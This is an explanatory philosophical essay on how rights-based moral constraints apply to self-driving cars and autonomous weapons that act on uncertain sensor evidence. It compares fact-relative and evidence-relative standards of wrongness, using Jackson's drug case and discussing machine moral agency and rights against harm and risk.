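# Rights-based constraints for machines that act on uncertain sensor evidence, and whether to judge them by the facts or by the evidence

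## Rights, constraints and machines that act on sensor data

A rights-based constraint is a moral rule that forbids certain ways of treating a person, especially killing or injuring them, even when breaking the rule would do more good than keeping it. Philosophers developed the idea for human agents and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, often used idealised examples in which the agent knows every relevant fact. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision) can now kill and injure too, and they act on output from cameras, radar and statistical models that is sometimes wrong. Anyone who writes a constraint for such a machine has to decide what it requires when the data do not settle what is in front of the machine, and whether a false reading can make an act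 wrong or excuse it.

### Rights and wronging

This section uses "right" in the sense that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) called a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. The duty can also be a duty not to act. A child's claim against abuse gives every other person a duty to refrain from it, whether or not they ever agreed to that duty, and a pedestrian has the same kind of claim not to be run down. Drivers owe her that duty, and so, presumably, do the people who design a car's software and put the car on the road. It is doubtful that a car can itself owe anybody anything, but this matters little because the duty can rest with those people, who keep it through the rule in the software.

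Some duties are not owed to any particular person. A rich man who gives nothing to charity may be breaking a duty, but not one he owes to any particular poor person. Breaking a duty owed to someone wrongs that person, and ordinarily calls for an apology and compensation.

Wronging a person also differs from making an outcome worse. A landslide that kills a walker makes the outcome worse but wrongs nobody. Conversely, in the well-known Transplant case, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses his organs to save five who are dying. Four more people survive than would have otherwise, but the surgeon has still wronged the man he killed.

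Breaching a right can be justified. Suppose an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one workman. Many philosophers think she may do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) calls this a lesser-evil justification. The workman keeps his right, which explains why a slight net gain would not have been enough and why many people think somebody should compensate his family. It is simplest to use "wronging" only for unjustified breaches.

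### Constraints and costs

Transplant illustrates the role of a constraint. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) uses the term for moral restrictions that may require an agent to do less good than she could, excluding those that arise from special relationships such as parenthood. Some writers treat certain constraints as absolute, while others allow an agent to override them, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe.

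Less obviously, a constraint forbids breaking a rule even to prevent more breaches of the same rule. If killing one innocent person would stop two murders elsewhere, the constraint still forbids the killing. Robert Nozick used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the opposing view, which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations. On that view, violations are bad events that everyone has reason to reduce. Believers in constraints think each agent must keep the rule in her own conduct, which is different from maximising how often people keep it.

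Engineers draw a related line when they write a motion planner, the part of the software that chooses a vehicle's path. The planner that Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built has both a cost and a constraint. The cost, J, grows as the car strays from its reference path or changes speed abruptly. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest J, but only among plans that satisfy, at each time step,

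Pr(no collision) ≥ p

where the designers choose p.

The designers of a planner that uses only penalties might assign 10,000 points to a collision with a person and 1 point to a minute's delay for one passenger. A 3% chance of the collision then counts for 300 points, so the car brakes unless braking would delay more than 300 passengers by a minute. Raising the collision penalty to a million points raises that threshold but does not remove it. The planner with a constraint rejects any plan that falls below p, however many minutes the plan would save passengers, and uses those minutes only to help rank the remaining plans.

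The planner's constraint partly resembles a moral one. It covers only the car's own collisions, so it does not require the car to ram one vehicle to prevent a pile-up among others. But the mathematics is the same whether or not the thing ahead has rights, and it does not determine the value of p.

### Liability to harm

A person can lose the right that a constraint protects. Suppose that Attacker, out of jealousy, is trying to kill Victim, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists thinks that Victim may throw it. Attacker is *liable to harm*, which means that he has no right not to be harmed by the grenade, no complaint afterwards, no claim to compensation and no permission to fight back. Legal liability is a separate matter. The philosopher Frowe summarises a widely accepted account on which a person becomes liable when she is sufficiently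 morally responsible for an unjustified threat, and harming her is necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, calls anyone who is not liable "innocent". The word describes a person's responsibility for the threat in question, not her general character.

Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility for a threat makes a person liable to be killed in defense against it. In one test case, a careful driver with a well-maintained car loses control through no fault of her own, and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows up the car with her in it. If liability requires blame, she is not liable. Jeff McMahan holds that she is, because she knew that driving carries risks and chose to drive. Jonathan Quong holds that she is not, because the practice of prudent driving is justified overall and nobody has a right that others refrain from it. On either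 account, the pedestrian keeps his own right not to be killed, because he has threatened no one.

### From sensor readings to action

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot's operation as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. For a car, the cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, laser scanners and other instruments produce raw measurements.
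2. **Detection.** Software marks some part of the data as an object.
3. **Classification.** A trained model gives the object a probability of belonging to each of several categories, such as pedestrian, cyclist or debris.
4. **Prediction.** The software combines readings over time and estimates where the object is and where it will go.
5. **Action.** A planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

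The car then moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle starts again. In practice the parts run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the path planner 10 times, the flight controller 200 times and the three-dimensional map twice. Each part uses the latest output from the others, which may be slightly old. In half a second, the time between the drone's map updates, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres.

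Error can enter at every step, but much of it starts near the beginning. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) concentrates on two basic classes of perception error, misdetection and measurement noise. Measurement noise occurs when, for example, software detects a pedestrian but places her a metre from where she stands. A survey, *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), adds underlying causes: missing observations, biased training data, conditions that have changed since training, and inputs unlike anything in the training set. These errors spread because a poor estimate of an object's position leads to a poor prediction of its path, which the planner then uses.

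A system can also fail less visibly, when one part computes an uncertainty but doesn't pass it to the next. Shah and colleagues write that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive, even when some of their modules produce highly uncertain outputs. If a classifier finds a 97% chance that an object is a bag and a 3% chance that it is a person, but passes on only the more likely label, the planner receives "bag" and no information about the 3% chance.

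To measure the effect of such losses, Shah and colleagues compared two very similar prediction models, one of which also received the class probabilities. On data that included those probabilities, the closest prediction from the model that received them missed the true path by an average of 0.63 metres at three seconds ahead, compared with 0.72 metres for the other model. At eight seconds the figures were 5.00 and 5.62 metres, each with a standard error of nearly 0.4, so that difference could be due to chance. Keeping the probabilities therefore seems to bring a real but modest benefit over short time spans. The benefit also depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about three in a hundred of the shapes it gives a 3% chance of being a person are people.

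Newer "end-to-end" systems learn to go directly from sensor input to action, which blurs the boundaries between the steps. Gammelli and colleagues argue that these systems still perform the same underlying functions, but arrange them differently. Even so, an engineer who inspects such a system may not find an explicit figure of 3%.

### One shape in the road, three standards

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at night on an otherwise empty road. Its software estimates a 3% chance that a shape in the lane is a person and a 97% chance that it is a bag of rubbish, and the sensor data support exactly these estimates. Slowing down would delay the car by a few seconds and endanger nobody. If the car drives on, it will hit the shape, and if the shape is a person, that person will die. Does the car act wrongly if it drives on?

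Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" and argued for using all of them. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his definitions. The *fact-relative* standard judges an act by all the true facts, known or not. By this standard, if the shape was a bag, driving on was not wrong, because there was nobody whose right the car could breach. If the shape was a person, driving on was wrong, and saving a few seconds cannot justify it.

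The *evidence-relative* standard judges the act by what the available evidence supported at the time. That evidence is the same in both versions of the story, so the verdict must be the same. Driving on was wrong even if the shape was a bag, because a 3% chance of killing someone is far too great a risk to take to save a few seconds. The shape was most likely a bag, but that was not enough to make driving on permissible. Certainty is not required either. Had the data supported a chance of one in a billion, driving on would have been permissible even if the shape had turned out to be a person. The problem of risk thresholds is where to draw the line between those two probabilities.

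The *belief-relative* standard judges the act by what the agent believed, whether or not the evidence supported it. A car has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and the nearest equivalent is the figure or label its planner acts on. If that figure is 3%, the verdict matches the evidence-relative one. If the classifier has passed on only the label "bag", the verdicts differ. Running over a bag is harmless, so by the belief-relative standard the car did nothing wrong, although its sensor data gave ample reason to slow down.

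| Standard | The shape is a bag | The shape is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-relative | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Evidence-relative | Wrong | Wrong |
| Belief-relative, planner acts on "3% person" | Wrong | Wrong |
| Belief-relative, planner acts on "bag" | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The verdicts in the evidence-relative row are hard to reconcile with the idea of wronging someone. The act is wrong when the shape in the road is a bag and there is nobody to wrong, yet it is permissible in the one-in-a-billion case, where somebody dies. Which standard should govern a machine, and whether the same one should apply to designing it and to judging it afterwards, depends on arguments about guidance, blame and what victims can demand.

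### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the car's case, it is uncertain whether driving on will harm anyone. In other cases, harm is certain, but it is uncertain whether the person harmed has a right against it. Lazar illustrates both kinds of uncertainty with a demolition worker, Allie, and a man named Bruce. In the first pair of cases, Allie blows up a building to clear a site and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version she had checked the building, and the chance that it held anyone was 0.01. In the other she had heard a voice, and the chance was 0.8. In the second pair, a sniper is shooting into a crowd, and Allie blows up the building to stop a man on top of it. The man is Bruce, who is innocent and is holding a camera with a telephoto lens. Allie knows that she will kill him but not whether he is the sniper. On her evidence, the chance that he is innocent is again 0.01 in one version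 and 0.8 in the other.

The two doubts combine by multiplication:

Pr(harming someone who has a right against it) = Pr(harming someone) × Pr(that person is not liable, given the harm)

For the car, the first factor is 0.03 and the second is close to 1, because people in the road are almost never liable to be run over. A child who chases a ball into the road and a drunk asleep on it pose no unjustified threat. For an autonomous weapon aimed accurately at a man on a roof, the first factor is close to 1, because the strike is meant to harm him. If there is a 3% chance that he is not liable, the product is again about 0.03.

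Two acts may not be equally wrong even if the chance of killing multiplied by the chance that the victim is innocent is the same for both. Lazar holds that an act's wrongfulness rises roughly in proportion to the chance that it will kill, but at an increasing rate with the chance that the victim is innocent, at least where the harm is intentional. Quong's view of defensive harm also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose a homeowner shoots at a harmless visitor because he looks exactly like an escaped murderer. Her act is permissible on her evidence only because she falsely assumes that he has lost his right not to be harmed. A careful driver who loses control of her car makes no such assumption, so Quong concludes that the homeowner is liable to defensive harm and the driver is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-defence, David Clark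 objected in 2026 that mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone can also make a person liable. If Clark is right, the kind of mistake matters less to liability than Quong supposes.

The division between roads and war is one of emphasis, because doubt about whether a person is present arises in both. A strike can also kill people nearby whom no sensor detected. The sharper difference is how far better sensing can help. A better camera can settle whether a shape is a bag or a person, which is nearly the whole question on the road. It can also settle whether a man is holding a rifle or a telephoto lens, but it cannot settle so directly whether he is responsible for an unjustified threat, because that depends on what he has done and why he is there.

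## Choosing the standard: the facts or the evidence

The fact-relative and evidence-relative standards give different verdicts on the car that takes a 3% chance of killing someone and hits only a bag of rubbish. Philosophers who argue about which standard to prefer mostly discuss people rather than machines, and they repeatedly return to a case Frank Jackson published in 1991. In it, a sensible doctor prescribes a drug although she knows that another would be better.

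### Three drugs

Jill is treating John for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A would relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure John completely and the other would kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns 100 points to a full cure, 90 to a partial cure and −100 to John's death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the expected values (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) are

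EV(A) = 90

EV(B) = EV(C) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

Jill should prescribe A, although it is the one drug she knows is not the best for John. If the right act by the facts is the one that is actually best for him, prescribing A is certain to be wrong, while B and C each have an even chance of being right. If she followed a rule to choose whatever is most likely to be right by the facts, she would therefore prescribe B or C, with an even chance of curing John or killing him.

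That rule fails because it counts wrong acts but ignores how far each falls short of the best available act. An act's shortfall is the value of the best available act minus its own value. Drug A falls 10 points short of the cure and the killer drug falls 200 points short, so the expected shortfall is 10 for A and 0.5 × 200 = 100 for either of the others. Ranking acts from lowest to highest expected shortfall always gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected value, because the expected value of the best act (here 100) is the same whichever drug Jill picks.

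Better evidence can change what Jill should prescribe. If p is the chance that B is the cure, B has an expected value of 200p − 100, which exceeds 90 only when p is above 0.95. If Jill is 90% sure of B, she should still prescribe A. A value of −100 is very mild for a death, and at −10,000 she would need to be about 99.9% sure. A planner that receives only the classifier's most likely label has the same flaw as the coin-tossing rule, because it ignores how bad the outcome would be if that label were wrong.

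Jackson's case is less of a problem for a constraint than for a duty to do what is best. John has a claim that Jill not kill him, but he may have no claim to the best possible drug. If Jill only has to avoid breaching his claims, then A is permissible by the facts, and it is the only drug she knows to be permissible. The difficulty returns when the safe option involves a small breach. Suppose a car's brakes fail in a narrow street. It can stop by scraping along a parked van, or it can pass the van on the left or the right and coast to a halt. One side is clear and someone is lying on the other, but the sensors don't show which. By the facts, scraping the van needlessly breaches its owner's rights, because one side was clear, but the car should still do it.

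### Guidance and blame

Supporters of the evidence-relative standard rely heavily on cases like Jill's. Michael Zimmerman argues, as Sepielli reports in *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, that if the fact-relative standard were correct, a conscientious person in her position would knowingly do wrong. Zimmerman (2006) considered three views of what moral obligation concerns: maximising actual value, maximising expected value, or doing what one perceives as maximising actual value. He rejected the first and third and defended a refined version of the second. He also conceded that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what she ought to do when she does not know what she ought to do. One difficulty is that people can be as unsure of what their evidence supports as they are of the facts.

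Two further arguments support the evidence-relative standard. The first is that moral principles should help people decide, and telling Jill to prescribe whichever drug is the cure does not help her. The second is that the standard fits how people praise and blame. They would blame Jill for prescribing B even if she were lucky and John recovered, but nobody would blame her for prescribing A. Weatherson similarly holds, in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), that a driver who runs a red light acts immorally even if she never harms anyone, because she endangers people.

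The belief-relative standard can make an act permissible through carelessness, though either consideration might seem to support it just as well, since people act on what they believe. Suppose Jill skims the literature, misreads it and becomes certain that B is the cure. By the belief-relative standard, she may prescribe it. By the evidence-relative standard, she may not, because the literature still supports only even odds.

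### What the facts have in their favour

Peter Graham defends the fact-relative standard, with some qualifications, against these objections. In a case from Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that flipping it will only turn on the light, but somebody has wired the switch to a bomb, and flipping it will kill twenty innocent people. Most people feel that Chen does nothing wrong if she flips it. Graham replies that she acts wrongly but is not blameworthy. He compares her to someone who mistakenly takes a stranger's jacket from a cloakroom because it looks identical to his own. That person has violated the owner's right, but indignation at him would be out of place. Someone can also be blameworthy without acting wrongly. Chen would be blameworthy if she refused to help Gomez,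 even though flipping the switch would in fact be wrong.

If Graham is right, the argument from blame is weak even when applied to human beings. Both sides can agree that blame depends on the evidence a person had. They disagree about whether wrongness also depends on that evidence, and facts about blame cannot settle that disagreement.

Graham answers the argument from guidance by arguing that a fact-relative theory can guide people if they combine it with a reasonable method for deciding under uncertainty. He imagines a selfish person who comes to accept hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Hedonism isn't about evidence, but the selfish person can use it to compare the possible results of each option, weigh them by their chances, and choose. A conscientious person can do the same with a fact-relative theory of wrongness. Graham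 adds that her needing decision theory as well as the moral theory is no objection, because people need logic to apply even an evidence-relative theory.

This answer also deals with the drug case. A blog post, *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), reports Graham's view that a conscientious agent would accept a certain but minor wrong to avoid the risk of a grave one. Jill would do so by prescribing drug A. Graham must therefore accept that a conscientious person sometimes knowingly does wrong, which Zimmerman finds unacceptable. This seems tolerable in the case of the van, because the owner has a real complaint and somebody should pay for the paintwork, but it is much odder to think that Jill owes John an apology for prescribing drug A.

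One argument for the fact-relative standard, which G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson have also defended, appeals to advice. Suppose Jill telephones a pharmacist who knows that B is the cure. The pharmacist will tell her that she ought to prescribe B, even though her own evidence favours A. If the pharmacist is answering the question Jill asked, then her question was about the facts.

One objection, from the blog post, is that advisers who know only a little more than the person they advise also speak this way. A pharmacist who is 97% sure that B is the cure will recommend it, since its expected value on his evidence is 94. One who is 80% sure will recommend A, because B's expected value is then only 60, even though he knows, as Jill does, that A is not the best drug. A pharmacist's advice follows his better evidence, and it matches the facts only when that evidence is good enough.

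Defenders of the fact-relative standard can also point out that conscientious people look for more evidence before they act. Suppose a test would show Jill which drug is the cure. If her evidence already settles what is right, she can do right by prescribing A, and it is unclear why she should bother with the test. An evidence-relative theorist can reply that testing is one of Jill's options. Running the test and then prescribing the cure has an expected value of 100 minus any value lost by testing. If that loss is less than 10 points, prescribing A without the test is wrong on her present evidence. A car has the same option whenever it can slow down and take more readings before it reaches the shape in the road. The reply is sound, but the test is worth running only because it makes a full cure more likely, and whether John is cured is a matter of fact.

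Sepielli mentions another argument for judging by the facts, which is that a person's obligations would otherwise change whenever new evidence came in. This objection does not seem serious, because a planner that recalculates a car's path ten times a second also changes what the car should do ten times a second, and that is not paradoxical.

For a theory of rights, the victim's position matters most. Each of the twenty people has a claim not to be killed, and Chen's ignorance does not weaken it. In *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, Zimmerman discusses a smaller example from W. D. Ross, in which someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday. If the borrower posts it in good time and the parcel gets lost, she has done what her evidence supported, but the lender still lacks the book he was promised. Whether she has kept her promise depends on whether she promised to deliver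 the book or only to take suitable steps. Ross proposed a fact-relative view of obligation in *The Right and the Good* but later rejected it in *Foundations of Ethics*.

An evidence-relative theorist can grant that the lender had a claim to the book itself and Chen's victims to their lives, and still deny that the borrower or Chen acted wrongly. On this view, whether a right was breached depends on the facts, and whether the breach was justified depends on the evidence. This is a natural compromise, but it strangely implies that the victims lost something they had a right to and nobody wronged them. How strange this is depends on whether people have claims against harm itself or only against others taking certain risks with them.

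### One "ought" or several

Sepielli sorts the participants in this dispute into debaters and dividers. Debaters, including Graham, Thomson and Zimmerman, think there is a single question about what a person ought to do, and disagree about whether the facts or the evidence answer it. Dividers, including Parfit, think "ought" has at least two legitimate senses and that the interesting task is to explain how they are related. Sepielli opens with the 2000 American football draft, in which the San Francisco 49ers passed over Tom Brady, who became one of the game's greatest players, and chose the quarterback Giovanni Carmazzi, who never played for them in the regular season. A divider can say that the team should have chosen Brady in one sense and was right to choose Carmazzi in another.

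Sepielli connects the two senses through the idea of trying. He argues that a person subjectively ought to do whatever would be her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. Critics might object that the two senses then conflict in Jill's case, since she is certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe A. They may conclude that she needs a third, authoritative "ought" to settle the conflict. Sepielli denies that she would experience any conflict, because she has already taken into account that A is certain not to be best when working out her best try. In an analogy he borrows from John Broome, a just division of goods may be nobody's favourite, but this does not reopen the question of whether to adopt it, because its justice already reflects everyone's interests.

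Graham rejects the divider's approach. He thinks that a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong for her to do is asking one unambiguous question, and that the dispute is about its answer. *What's at Stake* replies that the question has no fixed answer, because people who assess it from different positions treat different evidence as relevant. It holds that what a conscientious person ultimately cares about is objective and comes in degrees, but that she should decide what to do by her evidence. Graham and Zimmerman both seem able to accept all of this except how it uses the word "wrong".

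The word "wrong" may still matter after the event. Sepielli notes that someone who thinks her past act was wrong may apologise or offer compensation, and that someone who thinks a stranger is using force wrongly may step in to stop him, so people with different views of wrongness may behave differently in such cases. A divider can answer that it would be better to ask directly who should compensate whom and who may step in, without first deciding what was wrong "simply speaking". Sepielli leaves the matter to substantive ethics.

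The divider's approach has an extra advantage for machines. Graham's argument for a single sense of "wrong" relies on one conscientious person who both deliberates and acts. With a self-driving car, engineers deliberate months in advance, the planner selects a path in a fraction of a second, and other people assess the result later. They have different evidence and different decisions to make, so there is less reason to expect one standard to serve for all of them. But a conscientious engineer can still wonder whether releasing the software would be wrong, and the old debate applies to that decision just as it does to Jill's.

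### Whether a machine can have duties

Nobody blames a planner the way people would blame a reckless Jill. Graham uses P. F. Strawson's account of blame, on which a person is blameworthy for an act only if guilt, resentment or indignation would be an appropriate response to it. A pedestrian's widow may feel rage at the car that killed him, but a present-day motion planner cannot feel guilt or understand her resentment. So the argument that the evidence-relative standard fits our practice of blame does not apply to the machine's own acts.

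This has little bearing on the choice of standard. If Graham is right that wrongness and blame do not always coincide, the argument from blame was already weak. It also still applies to the people who build and deploy the machine, whom others can blame for what they knew or should have found out. The argument from guidance becomes stronger, because a person who does not know something can sometimes phone a pharmacist, whereas a planner with half a second to act has only its software, its stored data and the readings it has received.

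A deeper doubt is whether the machine's acts can be right or wrong at all. Graham mentions the common view that morality applies only to beings who have the concepts of right and wrong, which would explain why small children and most animals cannot act wrongly. Philosophers who write about robots often use a scale by James Moor, which Formosa and Ryan explain in *Making Moral Machines*.

| Moor's type | What it requires | Example |
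|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its effects matter morally | A kettle that can burn someone's hand |
| Implicit ethical agent | Designers have built safe or decent behaviour into it | A cash machine that pays out the correct amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It represents ethical principles and applies them to new situations | A car that counts pedestrians and swerves towards the fewer, in order to maximise happiness |
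| Full ethical agent | All of the above, with consciousness, intentionality and free will | An ordinary adult |

A car whose planner rejects any path with too high a chance of a collision is near the border between the second type and the third. Formosa and Ryan admit that this border is unclear in places. They count the car that counts pedestrians as an explicit agent because it makes a judgement, however crude, about the value of lives. A planner that avoids a pedestrian and a concrete post equally does not seem to make any such judgement.

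Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. His requirements include significant independence from its programmers and operators, and behaviour that people can explain only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* describes an even less demanding, "behaviourist" conception, on which anything acts morally if it causes effects that people can evaluate as right or wrong. This conception makes it easy to say that a car acted wrongly, but it requires so little that a guard dog would also be a moral agent.

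Sceptics also require that a machine appreciate reasons. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot do this and only follow rules set in advance. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that they relied on an outdated picture of AI, and cites AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go better than any human being. AlphaGo shows that a machine can do far more than follow rules that somebody wrote out, but winning at Go never requires treating another person's claim as a reason, so the example does not show that a machine can do so. To show that, the reply would need an example of a machine that refrains from an act because of how it would affect somebody else, and some account of how to distinguish this from a trained habit of refraining.

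Having a duty that corresponds to someone's right requires more than thin agency, because whoever breaches such a duty ordinarily has to make amends. A car can play a recorded apology, but it has no money and nothing at stake. The philosopher Steve Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, observes that if robots are tools, robot ethics concerns only the responsibilities of human beings. That fits today's cars and weapons well enough. The claim that such a car has a duty not to hit pedestrians is best read as shorthand for what its makers and operators owe pedestrians. The shorthand is harmless as long as it does not suggest that the makers have handed the duty over to the car. Peter Asaro, in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, makes the related recommendation that we consider a robot and the people who design and use it as one "socio-technical system".

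### Robots without constraints

In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", a chapter in *Robot Ethics 2.0* (edited by Lin, Abney and Jenkins, 2017), Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue, according to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book, that a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. A consequentialist ethics judges acts only by how good their results are. They add that it may nevertheless be impermissible for human beings, who are moral agents, to create such robots.

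The argument can be reconstructed in four steps, of which the first and third supply what the conclusion seems to need.

1. Constraints apply only to the acts of moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents, so no constraint applies to what a robot does.
3. A robot's behaviour still makes the world better or worse, as a landslide does, and this is the only moral assessment left.
4. So it is best for a robot to do whatever has the best results, including things that would be wrong for a person to do.

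In the Transplant case, the argument implies that a surgical robot should kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. An engineer who builds the robot to do this may still wrong the man it kills.

The move from the third step to the fourth needs care. If robots are not moral agents, then neither a constraint nor a duty to bring about the best results applies to them. The conclusion can only mean that the robot killing the one and saving the five would be a better event, in the way that a landslide missing a village is a better event than one hitting it. Someone who believes in constraints can accept this, because she never denied that five survivors are better than one. But she denies that a person may bring about the better event by killing, and a person must decide what the robot will do before it does anything.

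So it matters whether building the robot is like killing in the relevant ways. A contractor who deliberately sets off a landslide above an occupied house wrongs the people inside, and it makes no difference that he acts through falling rocks. An engineer who programs a robot to kill patients for their organs seems to be in the same position. Her defenders might reply that she does not know whom the robot will kill, and that her rule makes everyone safer. Suppose six people are equally likely to occupy each of the six places in such a case. Each has a 5/6 chance of dying without the rule and a 1/6 chance with it.

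Lower risk for everybody cannot be enough to release the engineer from the constraint against killing. The reply that it is enough has some appeal when the robot is a car that steers away from five people and hits one. But the arithmetic is the same in the hospital, and few people would willingly be treated in a hospital that ran on this rule. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves may well be right that constraints do not bind robots, but the engineer still needs a reason to think they do not govern the robot she builds.

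Their conclusion would also not settle the choice between facts and evidence. A consequentialist robot choosing among Jill's three drugs would still have to decide between A, which has an expected value of 90, and two others, one of which is in fact better. It should dispense A, for the same reason Jill should.

### Running on evidence and scoring by the facts

In 1971 Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of right action, which specifies what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. The two need not match. For example, a chess player trying to win chooses moves by rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, even though these rules don't define what counts as winning.

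A machine's decision procedure has to use its evidence. Software cannot directly follow the instruction "brake if the shape is a person", so an engineer has to write something like "brake if the estimated chance of a person exceeds 0.1%". Supporters of the fact-relative criterion can accept this limit because it applies only to procedures. They treat the rule as a way to make grave breaches rarer, and Graham's combination of a fact-relative theory with decision theory has the same structure. If supporters of the fact-relative and evidence-relative criteria measure the seriousness of outcomes in the same way, they will recommend the same procedure, since minimising expected shortfall is equivalent to maximising expected value.

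A design can be scored against the facts even though the machine cannot consult them. Suppose a dispensing machine treats 1,000 patients like John, and an independent coin toss for each patient determines whether B or C is the cure. A machine that always gives A scores 90 per patient. One that always gives B kills about 500 patients, and its score will almost certainly average within 10 points of zero. The machine that gives B has an even chance of outscoring the one that gives A in a single case, but practically no chance over 1,000 cases. As the number of cases grows, a score based on actual outcomes agrees more closely with the evidence-relative ranking.

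This depends on the errors being independent. If the same drug is lethal to every patient, the machine that always gives B either cures all 1,000 or kills all 1,000, and adding more patients does not even out the result. Cars that run identical software face some risk of this. If the classifier mistakes people in a certain kind of raincoat for rubbish bags, every car in the fleet will make the same mistake. We would then learn very little about the danger from the total number of collisions in dry weather.

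Scores based on facts also test the evidence itself. If a car drives past a shape that it gave a 3% chance of being a person, engineers can learn almost nothing about whether 3% was right from finding out what that one shape was. But if the figure is right, about 3,000 of 100,000 such shapes should turn out to be people. If 6,000 do, the figure was wrong, and the car was probably taking risks that the available evidence did not support. So an engineer who cares only about the evidence-relative standard still has to collect the facts to tell whether her machine meets it.

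Another reason not to score a design only by whether the car acted well on its own readings is that a manufacturer could improve that score by removing sensors. A car without a thermal camera has no evidence of the person lying in the dark, so by that measure it does nothing wrong when it drives over him. *What's at Stake* contains a similar objection to treating right action as a goal in itself, since an agent could reach that goal by making herself so incompetent that morality demanded very little of her. Counting deaths would show that the car without the camera is worse. An evidence-relative theorist can also fault the design, provided that she judges the manufacturer and not only the car, because the manufacturer had good evidence that a car without the camera would kill more people.

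When each standard is applied to the right person at the right time, the two seldom lead to different machine designs. They still lead to different verdicts in the one-in-a-billion case where careful engineers have fitted good sensors, the probabilities are accurate, and the car follows a sensible rule but kills someone anyway. Under the fact-relative standard, the victim was wronged, though nobody is to blame. Under the evidence-relative standard, there was no wrong act, so if the victim's family can still demand anything, it must be on some other ground.

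## What people can claim: protection from harm, from risk and from mistakes

A rule that keeps a machine from wronging people has to start from what those people have a right to. A car that recklessly endangers a pedestrian but misses her has wronged her if she has a right against undue risk, but not if she has a right only against harm. Whether an act violates a right against undue risk depends on the evidence, because how risky the act is depends on what the evidence supports. The choice between these rights also determines who has a complaint after a death that nobody could have foreseen, a case where the fact-relative and evidence-relative standards still disagree.

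### A right not to be harmed

One reason to give people a claim against harm but not against risk is that a risk seems to take nothing from the person who faces it. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, sets out an argument of this kind by Stephen Perry, with the example of a toxin that makes a quarter of the workers who breathe it severely ill. In the simplest version, each worker either has the bodily traits that let the toxin act or lacks them, and a worker who lacks them was never going to fall ill. The 25% describes the group, and people rely on it only because they cannot tell which workers have the traits. The same reasoning applies to a shape in the road with a 3% chance of being a person, since the shape either is a person or is not.

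A right against harm also gives the victim of an unforeseeable accident a complaint. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's well-known example, a woman lights her gas stove with no reason to suspect a fault, and it explodes and kills her neighbour. If he had a right that she not kill him, she has breached it, and his family can make a claim even though nobody can blame her.

Near misses are the main difficulty for a right against harm. In Steigleder's example, Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger, but the magazine turns out to be empty. Jones seems to have a serious complaint, and Steigleder thinks Smith acted wrongly even if Jones never noticed. A defender of the right against harm can blame Smith for being reckless, but this does not explain why Smith owes an apology to Jones in particular.

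### A right not to face undue risk

Steigleder derives a right against risk from the right against harm. If everyone has a duty to Jones not to kill him, but people usually cannot tell beforehand which of their dangerous acts will kill, a general permission to endanger him would leave him with little protection. The relevant danger is the one a reasonable person would have to assume, so Smith violates Jones's right even though the magazine is empty.

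Perry also accepts a right against risk, although he denies that risks are harms. He argues that people's interest in not being harmed is weighty enough to give them a secondary interest in not being put in danger. John Oberdiek doubts that this secondary interest is strong enough to place other people under a duty, and appeals to autonomy instead. He compares a risk to hidden traps around a walker, which leave her fewer safe ways to go whether or not she knows about them. Steigleder objects that a worker whom the toxin cannot affect loses no safe option by breathing it, and that well-fenced roadworks infringe no one's rights even though they limit where people can walk. These objections seem right. Traps are bad mainly because they injure people, and someone asleep in the road has a claim against the car whatever options she has lost.

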